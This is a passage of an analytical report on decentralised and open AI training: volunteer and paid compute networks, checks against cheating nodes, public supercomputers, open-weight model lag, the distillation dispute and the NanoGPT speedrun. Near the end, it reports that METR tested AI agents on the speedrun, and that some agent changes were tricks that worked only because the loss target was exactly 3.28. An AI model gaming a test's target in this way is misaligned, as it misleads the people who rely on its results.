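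The nodes that write answers still need new versions of the model. A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes more than two hours to download at 60 Mbps. Asynchronous reinforcement learning reduces the waiting by letting nodes write answers with an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads.

Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight reasoning model. More than 800 nodes generated answers for the training. The training software compares answers to the same problem, so a group of equally good answers does not help improve the model. The project discarded those groups and therefore needed more answers for each update, which shifted even more of the work to the scattered nodes. Those nodes used four times as much compute as the nodes that adjusted the parameters.

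*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The paper says it is unclear whether decentralised training was to blame, because other reinforcement learning projects may share the same flaws. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

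Separate experiments are easier still, because a trial run that fits on one participant's machines needs no connection to anyone else's until the participant reports the result. Final training runs take only a small part of most research budgets, so an open project could do much of its research this way. It would still need the methods above for any trial too large for one participant.

### Machines that leave, lag or cheat

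Volunteers' computers come and go. During the 40 days of training Pluralis-8B, contributed machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, with about 61 present at any moment. The software that feeds text through the stages sends more work to faster machines and skips any that have failed. In smaller tests, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed, but it went worse when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

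Pluralis also limited who could join. A machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbps download speed. An admission server assigned each newcomer to a stage that was short of capacity, since the slowest stage limits how fast the whole model trains. A machine that failed to complete two out of three rounds of averaging lost its place.

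A newcomer's copy of the model is out of date by the time it has downloaded, so their computer spends 400 steps receiving newer parameters and then runs 100 practice steps before its work counts. At about 49 seconds a step, that takes nearly seven hours, so somebody who lent a computer only overnight would contribute very little.

Dishonest participants are a different problem, since one bad update can damage everybody's copy of the model. Pluralis checked that machines were running unmodified software and gave them signed credentials, which other machines could verify. Covenant-72B used a blockchain to reward contributors, which gave people a reason to fake work. Its validator, a program that scores submissions, tested whether an update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that node with the improvement on other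 text, because an update copied from another node would do no better on the assigned text. The software scaled all updates to similar sizes so that no single one would dominate.

These checks leave some submitted work unused. In each round of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates, but the project used only 16.9 of them. Nearly a third went unused, partly because the project kept spare nodes ready to replace any that left. The 94.5% figure for time spent computing does not account for this unused work. A prediction test might also miss an update that improves ordinary predictions while teaching the model something harmful.

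Open participation still depended on a central organiser. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages of its model and did all the averaging. Those two stages had 24 machines, each with a rated speed of about 504 trillion FLOP/s. If the 20 machines it ran in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing speed. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some projects aimed to be.

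### Why a company's data centres are different

Companies also want to train across many sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, to distinguish it from decentralised training, which uses machines belonging to different owners. The methods overlap, but a company can choose its hardware, trust every machine and pay for better connections.

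Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, 100 million times as much as a 60 Mbps connection. The sites could synchronise a model with 72 trillion parameters in under a quarter of a second. They could do this after every batch, using ordinary data parallelism and avoiding the quality loss that comes from synchronising less often. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

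Google DeepMind has shown that a company can manage with much less bandwidth. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using connections of 2,000 to 5,000 Mbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 840 Mbps, compared with 198,000 Mbps for ordinary data parallelism.

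Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that train at their own pace. A central program collects their changes to the model one piece at a time, without waiting for every group, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested the system with two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. When the central program went ahead as soon as one group was ready, the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. When the program waited briefly for more groups, the score recovered to 37.0%, and no chips were left idle.

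They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure.

Eight groups matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Douillard's comparison, they averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. This looks better than the 1.5-fold loss of compute that Epoch AI gives for eight nodes. One possible reason is that the method compares more favourably with ordinary training as models get larger, as Douillard and colleagues found. Another is that a 1.5-fold difference in compute may be too small to see in benchmark averages. Either way, the result doesn't carry over directly to volunteers, because Google could put many identical, trusted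 chips in each of its eight groups, while a volunteer network of the same total size might have thousands of small nodes.

### The largest runs so far

The next table compares the main decentralised runs with three models trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP figures are estimates (6 × parameters × tokens), except those for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B.

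| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet, invited nodes | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Internet, invited nodes | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet, open to anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% on MMLU |
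| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet, open to anyone with the hardware | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Loss slightly above a centralised run's |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% on MMLU |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% on MMLU |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% on MMLU |

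In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative training run yet over the internet. The model did about as well as two models of similar size trained in data centres, beating both on MMLU but trailing them on some tests of common sense. Each node had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more than twice as fast as H100s, so the participants were closer to small data centres than to households.

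The 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half its compute, but this doesn't prove that training over the internet loses no efficiency. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, two years of progress should have cut the compute needed to a ninth. The shortfall could come from the internet methods or from weaknesses in the data or settings. In small experiments on the same data, SparseLoCo did better than ordinary training on several of the tests, which suggests that the internet methods aren't the cause. But nobody has trained a second 72-billion-parameter model in one data centre to check.

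The earlier runs are equally hard to interpret. INTELLECT-1 did worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which had 40% more compute, but Epoch AI's capability index ranks it level with a small Qwen model that used similar compute at about the same time. In its first run, Consilience, from the company Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU but nearly as well as INTELLECT-1 on a test of everyday physical knowledge. It also used different data and a different training method, so its low MMLU score doesn't show how much training over the internet hurt performance.

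The cleanest comparison comes from Pluralis-8B, whose team also trained the same design on a dedicated cluster and got only a slightly lower loss. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines. However, the cluster run lasted only 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the public run. The public run was also small. Its 330 contributed machines did 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days, about as much as 22 H100s would do in that time at 40% utilisation.

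All of these runs are far smaller than those of the leading laboratories. Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of a leading model. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically possible. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported 64 times the compute if the nodes had sent only a quarter of each update, at 4 bits per number, and about four times that if they had also kept training while sending it. That would be a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about a seventh of the compute in the example.

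Covenant-72B already compresses its updates far more than that estimate assumes, so bandwidth may allow even larger runs. But the losses in quality could add up, and nobody has tested all the methods together at that size. Epoch AI is more doubtful that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

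## How much compute could open projects gather?

If internet connections can carry much larger runs, an open project is limited mainly by how many chips people will lend it, rent to it or buy for it. The research programme in the earlier example needs 10^27 FLOP, including 10^26 for the final run. That would take about 79,000 H100s running continuously for a year at 40% utilisation, which is 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

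### Volunteers

Folding@home holds the record for volunteer computing. Its members' computers reached a combined 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s early in the Covid pandemic, when the project was studying the virus's proteins. According to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company building a network for training models on other people's machines, the project had 2 million devices with a combined speed fifteen times that of the largest supercomputer at the time. Running continuously at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, they would need about 1.3 years to do 10^26 FLOP and 13 years to do 10^27.

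Real training would take longer, because protein simulations split into independent jobs and most training doesn't. Folding@home's devices were also slow, averaging about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or an 800th of an H100's peak. Today's best home machines are much faster. Those that outsiders contributed to Pluralis-8B delivered very roughly 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, so about half a million of them, a quarter of the number of devices in Folding@home, could supply the compute for the whole programme. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, had more than 5 million participants.

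But few people own a machine that meets Pluralis's requirements. Volunteers also pay for their own electricity, which comes to about $660 a year for a machine that draws 500 watts around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gensyn argues that such costs naturally limit volunteer projects. It is also unclear whether a much larger project could coordinate its machines. Pluralis-8B had only about 61 contributed machines at a time, and nobody has tried its methods with thousands of times as many.

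Volunteers have already trained strong AI systems when the work is easy to split up. Between 2017 and 2021, their computers played more than ten million games for Leela Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Volunteers could help with a language model's reinforcement learning in much the same way.

### Networks that pay their members

Some networks pay people for the use of their chips. The largest one that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Running continuously, it would take about 3.5 years to perform 10^26 FLOP and 35 years to perform 10^27. One of the largest data centres could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

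Even Templar's figure may be too high. Covenant-72B's training used up to 20 nodes at a time, and 20 nodes with the minimum of eight B200 chips each would have a rated speed of only about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Templar's figure may be higher because some nodes had more chips, or because Epoch AI used the chips' faster rated speed for less precise arithmetic.

Optimists point to Bitcoin as evidence that payment can attract far more hardware. The network rewards people with new coins for running specialised computers. Epoch AI values this equipment and its infrastructure at about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's speed by what one mining company paid per unit of speed. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

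Gensyn compares electricity instead. Bitcoin uses roughly 150 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 17 gigawatts, more than fifteen times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. This comparison greatly overstates the precedent, because AI hardware costs far more per watt. At New Carlisle's ratio of cost to power, 17 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost more than $500 billion. The $30 billion is a better guide to how much investment a network could attract.

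Bitcoin mining chips can't train models because they do only one kind of calculation. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent because its miners used several million ordinary graphics cards until mining ended in 2022. At its peak, the network used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

Bitcoin's income is harder to copy. New networks can pay early members in a coin that may rise in value, but Gensyn warns that this can attract a large supply of machines without creating any demand for their work. People want bitcoins for themselves, whereas a training network needs somebody to want its model. If anyone can download the model free, the network's coin has no obvious claim on the revenue. Pluralis plans to avoid this problem by not making its models open-weight.

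### Grants and public machines

In 2026 a nonprofit used more compute for one open model than Covenant-72B had used. Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and experiments as it works, began at Stanford University in 2024 on chips that Google donated. By 2025 it had one full-time employee. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls training a 32-billion-parameter model on chips that Google could take back at any time, and concluding that one person with borrowed infrastructure could take the project little further. The project then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that supports academic AI research, and grew to ten full-time staff.

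The next increase in scale came from a gift of compute by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori, announced in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to train a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The model finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned training compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times that of Covenant-72B.

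Over about 80 days of training, that averages 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to nearly 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take eight years.

A temporary supply of chips also affects which designs a team will risk. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a December deadline that left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would produce a better model than starting training immediately. It avoided designs that differed much from those of its two previous large runs, because a failed run could have used up the remaining time.

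Marin seems to have needed few trial runs for a model of this size. According to 虎嗅网, the smaller models that tested its design used only about 1% as much compute as the main run. The two previous large runs used about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP between them, or about 8% as much as the main run. Counting only these runs, the main run took more than 90% of the compute, whereas for OLMo 3 the final runs took less than a fifth. Marin's true share is lower because it also ran other experiments. Still, the comparison suggests that a team can save a lot of compute by staying close to published designs, at least if it isn't trying to discover the next important algorithm.

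More compute wouldn't solve all of Marin's problems. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) places an earlier Marin model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer says that reinforcement learning has immature public software and very little good public data. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) works on a similar scale, since OLMo 3 took about 950 H100s for a year. Individual grants can be much smaller. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). At $2 per chip-hour, those credits would rent about 100 H100s for a year. Ai2 also builds models for researchers with even less compute. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models with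 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for studying how language models learn.

Governments own much larger machines. Germany's JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine could do 10^26 FLOP in about four months. It also hosts one of the European Union's "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and support in using them.

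Shared public machines can train very large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared European infrastructure. Engineers had considered this infeasible because of how the machines and their connections are built. But a project also needs months of time on a suitable machine, and thousands of other researchers want the same chips.

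The proposed facilities are larger than the existing machines. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If it did nothing else, one gigafactory could supply the whole 10^27 FLOP programme in under ten months, even with chips no faster than H100s. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly, are for facilities of similar size. In 2023 LAION, an open research group, petitioned for an international public facility with at least 100,000 AI chips.

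A US federal task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for academics. Even the whole sum would be enough to rent only about 25,000 H100s for the six years, at $2 an hour per chip. The pilot that began in 2024 has been much smaller and relies on computer time and other help from government agencies and companies.

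The next table compares these suppliers, assuming that each runs without pause and gives all its time to one programme.

| Supplier | Speed in FLOP/s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's cluster, 2026 | 3.9 × 10^17 | 8 years | 81 years |
| Templar, 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| JUPITER, the whole machine | 9.6 × 10^18 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
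| One European gigafactory, as proposed | 4 × 10^19 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| An AI data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^20 | 4 days | 39 days |

None of the suppliers that could finish the programme within a year exists in a form that an open project could use. Money is less of an obstacle than it appears from the table. Renting the chips would cost about $1.4 billion, or around 5% of the value of Bitcoin's equipment. A large government could afford that, but no government has committed that much to a single open AI research programme.

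### Could decentralised runs catch up?

The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Frontier runs grew about fivefold a year and were still about a thousand times larger. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that open projects will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects a network to reach only a fraction of idle AI chips. Much of the world's AI hardware may sit idle for long periods. In December 2025 the largest data centre held less than 2% of the total stock, so a network that borrowed a few per cent of the world's chips could match it. But companies with enough money for frontier training have little reason to join, because they can build data centres that train more efficiently. Even a network as large as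 the biggest data centre would lose some performance to methods that save bandwidth.

Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate how far networks could grow. It concludes that the largest ones, such as Prime Intellect's, could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, which would let the present growth last for three to six years. There is much less room to grow from Templar's estimated speed. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times as fast, and the data centre that Bitcoin's investment could buy would be about 330 times as fast. At 20-fold growth a year, that room would last between four months and two years, although longer training runs could extend it.

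Growth may already have slowed. Consilience 40B used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much in 2026. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but returning to the old one would be hard. To stay on the 20-fold trend, someone would have had to complete a run of nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the size of Marin's, by the end of 2026.

Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so decentralised runs may be closer to catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI's forecast assumed that frontier runs would keep growing fivefold a year. If frontier runs stayed at 10^26 FLOP instead, decentralised runs would have to grow about 210-fold from Covenant-72B to match them. That would take less than two years at the rate decentralised runs grew in the past.

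But Anthropic hasn't published the methods that made those runs so productive. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and public methods are a year behind, an open project would need 10^27 FLOP to match what Anthropic gets from 10^26 FLOP.

The smaller runs matter more for a project that aims only to follow the leading models. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 10- to 20-fold in the year after its release, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in 2027. That is two to four times what Marin used, so a somewhat larger grant could pay for it. This drop in compute depends on good methods becoming public, through papers, released models or independent rediscovery. Epoch AI expects improvements in algorithms and hardware to keep decentralised projects from falling very far behind, even if they never reach the frontier.

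### Companies that release their weights

An open project doesn't have to train its own AI researcher, because several companies publish the weights of models much stronger than any that a nonprofit or internet network has trained. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks.

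| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's lag had risen from 64 days to 93 in a month.

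Other general measures give similar results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. If each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a developer could close that gap with about 3.4 times as much compute or an equivalent gain in efficiency.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months by comparing the best open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of four to seven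 months, down from six to ten during most of 2025.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag, because developers can tune their models to the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The analysis covers an earlier period, so its figures may be too high for models from late 2026.

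For self-improvement, the relevant comparison is with the models that laboratories use internally. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's researchers were already working with unreleased models when METR visited. A group that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro as its AI researcher is therefore more than three months behind Anthropic's own staff, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

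Running such a model also takes a lot of hardware. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot describes the model as "3T-class", meaning about 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 19 H100s, which would cost $38 an hour to rent at $2 each. Few volunteers could run the model at home, but a university could afford to rent this hardware for a project, and many users could share one copy.

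### Who pays for open models

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon all paid for their models with company money. When the open community builds on the largest open models, it is mostly using compute that investors and customers paid for.

Moonshot earns money from Kimi K3.1 Pro by running it for customers. It began selling access on 23 October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set. Any company with enough chips can now offer the same model, so Moonshot has to compete with companies that paid nothing to develop it.

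Nathan Lambert therefore thinks the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects businesses to use open models more for repetitive, automated tasks. He expects success there to attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. He also thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. An open-weight developer gets less of that feedback because many people run its model outside the developer's own service.

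That forecast is only partly good news for self-improvement. A company whose customers want cheap models for repetitive work has a reason to release those, but not necessarily a model that is very good at AI research. A company can also stop publishing weights at any time. People could keep using the models it had already released, but those would soon be out of date.

Chinese companies have produced strong open-weight models even though China has relatively few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. This suggests that a developer with a much smaller share of the world's chips can stay within a few months of the leaders. It doesn't mean that Chinese laboratories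 are ahead overall, because American companies keep most of their strongest models closed.

### The dispute over distillation

American laboratories have another explanation for the small gap. They accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can then benefit from the stronger model's training compute without paying for it. Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax involved more than 13 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens and the buyer paid Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges would cost $2.6 million. A research programme of 10^27 FLOP costs more than 500 times as much.

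*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how the dispute over distillation grew in the autumn of 2026. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took action over the practice, Anthropic made further accusations, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop it. Chinese developers released few notable models in the same two months, and some observers took this as a sign that their progress had depended on distillation.

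Moonshot denies copying existing models and attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own work, including a new optimiser and new ways for the network to relate tokens to each other. 佘 says Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, and he considers this a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

The timing supports Moonshot's case only weakly. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so anything K3 had learned from other models would have carried over, and Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved. But Maier reports that Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, which can improve a model without another model's answers on tasks where a computer can check the results. A model can also benefit from both new designs and distillation, so evidence of one doesn't rule out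 the other. Settling the matter would require Moonshot's training data.

Some Chinese developers have their own objections to the shortcut. In late July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told about 2,000 of the company's AI researchers not to use other models' outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型*. He wanted ByteDance to give up some short-term benefits for long-term goals.

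The dispute affects how much compute an open project should expect to need. If open-weight developers have kept up mainly through better algorithms, a project that learns those algorithms can make further progress with its own chips. If they have relied heavily on distillation, the lag is as short as three months partly because of compute that closed laboratories paid for, and it could grow as those laboratories get better at protecting their outputs.

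## What can open communities discover on small budgets?

A project that can find better algorithms itself depends less on other people's chips and models. The longest public record of outsiders finding better algorithms is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan started it in 2024. Researchers also use it to test AI agents, because trying a new idea takes little more than a minute.

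### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires contestants to train a model on one machine with eight H100s, using a fixed collection of web text, until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had reached that loss in 45 minutes with his recreation of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants can change the model's design, the training method and nearly all the software, but not the text.

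The NanoGPT speedrun record fell to 12 minutes in October 2024, 5 in November and 3 the following January. It stayed there for about six months, then fell by another 20%, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments on chips their teachers had arranged. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that in June an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. At $2 per chip-hour, one attempt cost $12 at the start of the contest and now costs about 34 cents.

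*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the gain comes from doing less arithmetic rather than from using the chips better. The contest is therefore a rough measure of algorithmic efficiency, though only for a very small model.

In July, METR (2026) counted 38 contributors, ten of whom produced 90% of the total speedup. It interviewed two of the most prolific, who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent a total of $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for their records, some of it a sponsor's money. They usually worked on a single chip and rented the full machine only for final tests. One of them said that progress was limited by ideas, not computing power.

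METR roughly estimates that people had put 1,650 hours of work into the contest by April 2026, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. That is less than 0.02% of the $1.4 billion needed to rent chips for the example research programme. But the estimate leaves out the work of the researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries had made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas made it a further 3 times as fast, and ideas invented for the contest a further 1.6 times.

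Inventions became more common as fewer ideas were left to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Inventions took about eight times as much effort as borrowed ideas for each 1% gain in speed.

Training results vary by chance, so a contestant must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Machines also differ slightly in speed, so the contestant reruns the previous record on the same machine as the new method, and the maintainer checks the difference between the two times. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, the rerun took 86.74 and the new method took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference between the two runs from the official record, making the new record 85.58 seconds.

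### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters). Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024.

The parameters in each layer form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and so does each change to them. Mathematically, such a change combines many directions of different strengths, and a few strong ones often swamp the rest. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it by applying the following formula to each strength s five times:

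new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 1 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. The software gets the same effect by multiplying matrices, which AI chips do quickly. Jordan reports that Muon adds less than 2% to training time and lets the model learn as much from about a third less text.

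Muon's early development was also cheap. Jordan and his collaborators had worked out many of its details in a similar contest for training small image classifiers. The method for equalising the strengths came from a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein had sent to Jordan's group in draft.

Several developers have since used Muon in models thousands of times larger, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed two changes to work well in large runs, and that it then needed only about half as much compute as the usual optimiser. A volunteer contest found the idea, but a company with many more chips adapted it and showed that it was worth using at scale.

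One success doesn't show how often speedrun ideas transfer, and Jordan expects some not to, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024 he took the combined methods that had made the small model nearly four times as fast to train and applied them to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where they cut the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5. Part of the gain may have disappeared with only a twelvefold increase in size, though the two tests measured performance differently.

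Karpathy has since added many speedrun ideas to nanochat, his software for training small chatbots. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he says nanochat can train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 for about $73, while OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper chips account for some of that difference.

The contest can detect an idea like Muon, which already helps a small model, but would miss an algorithm that helps only in large runs.

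### What $10,000 buys from an AI agent

METR's July study used the speedrun to compare agents with people on cost. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and human researchers are better value above it.

In the interviews, the two contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that improved the time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The final figure was 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, for each 1%.

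METR ran six AI models once each, starting from the March 2026 record. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including fees for the model itself. METR then reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. With $10,000, people would have gained about 4%.

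For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same further gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 helped about as much as going from $2,500 to $5,000. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs. One of the human contributors had set 18 records with $3,000 of computing. Still, METR doubts that a thriftier agent would have made much more progress, because the gains were flattening anyway.

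The horizon depends heavily on what human work costs, which METR knows only roughly.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted ones worth 50 to 60% of their speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the software that feeds text to the chips, an idea it found by studying its own timing logs. He would have rejected tricks that worked only because the target was exactly 3.28, and he described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

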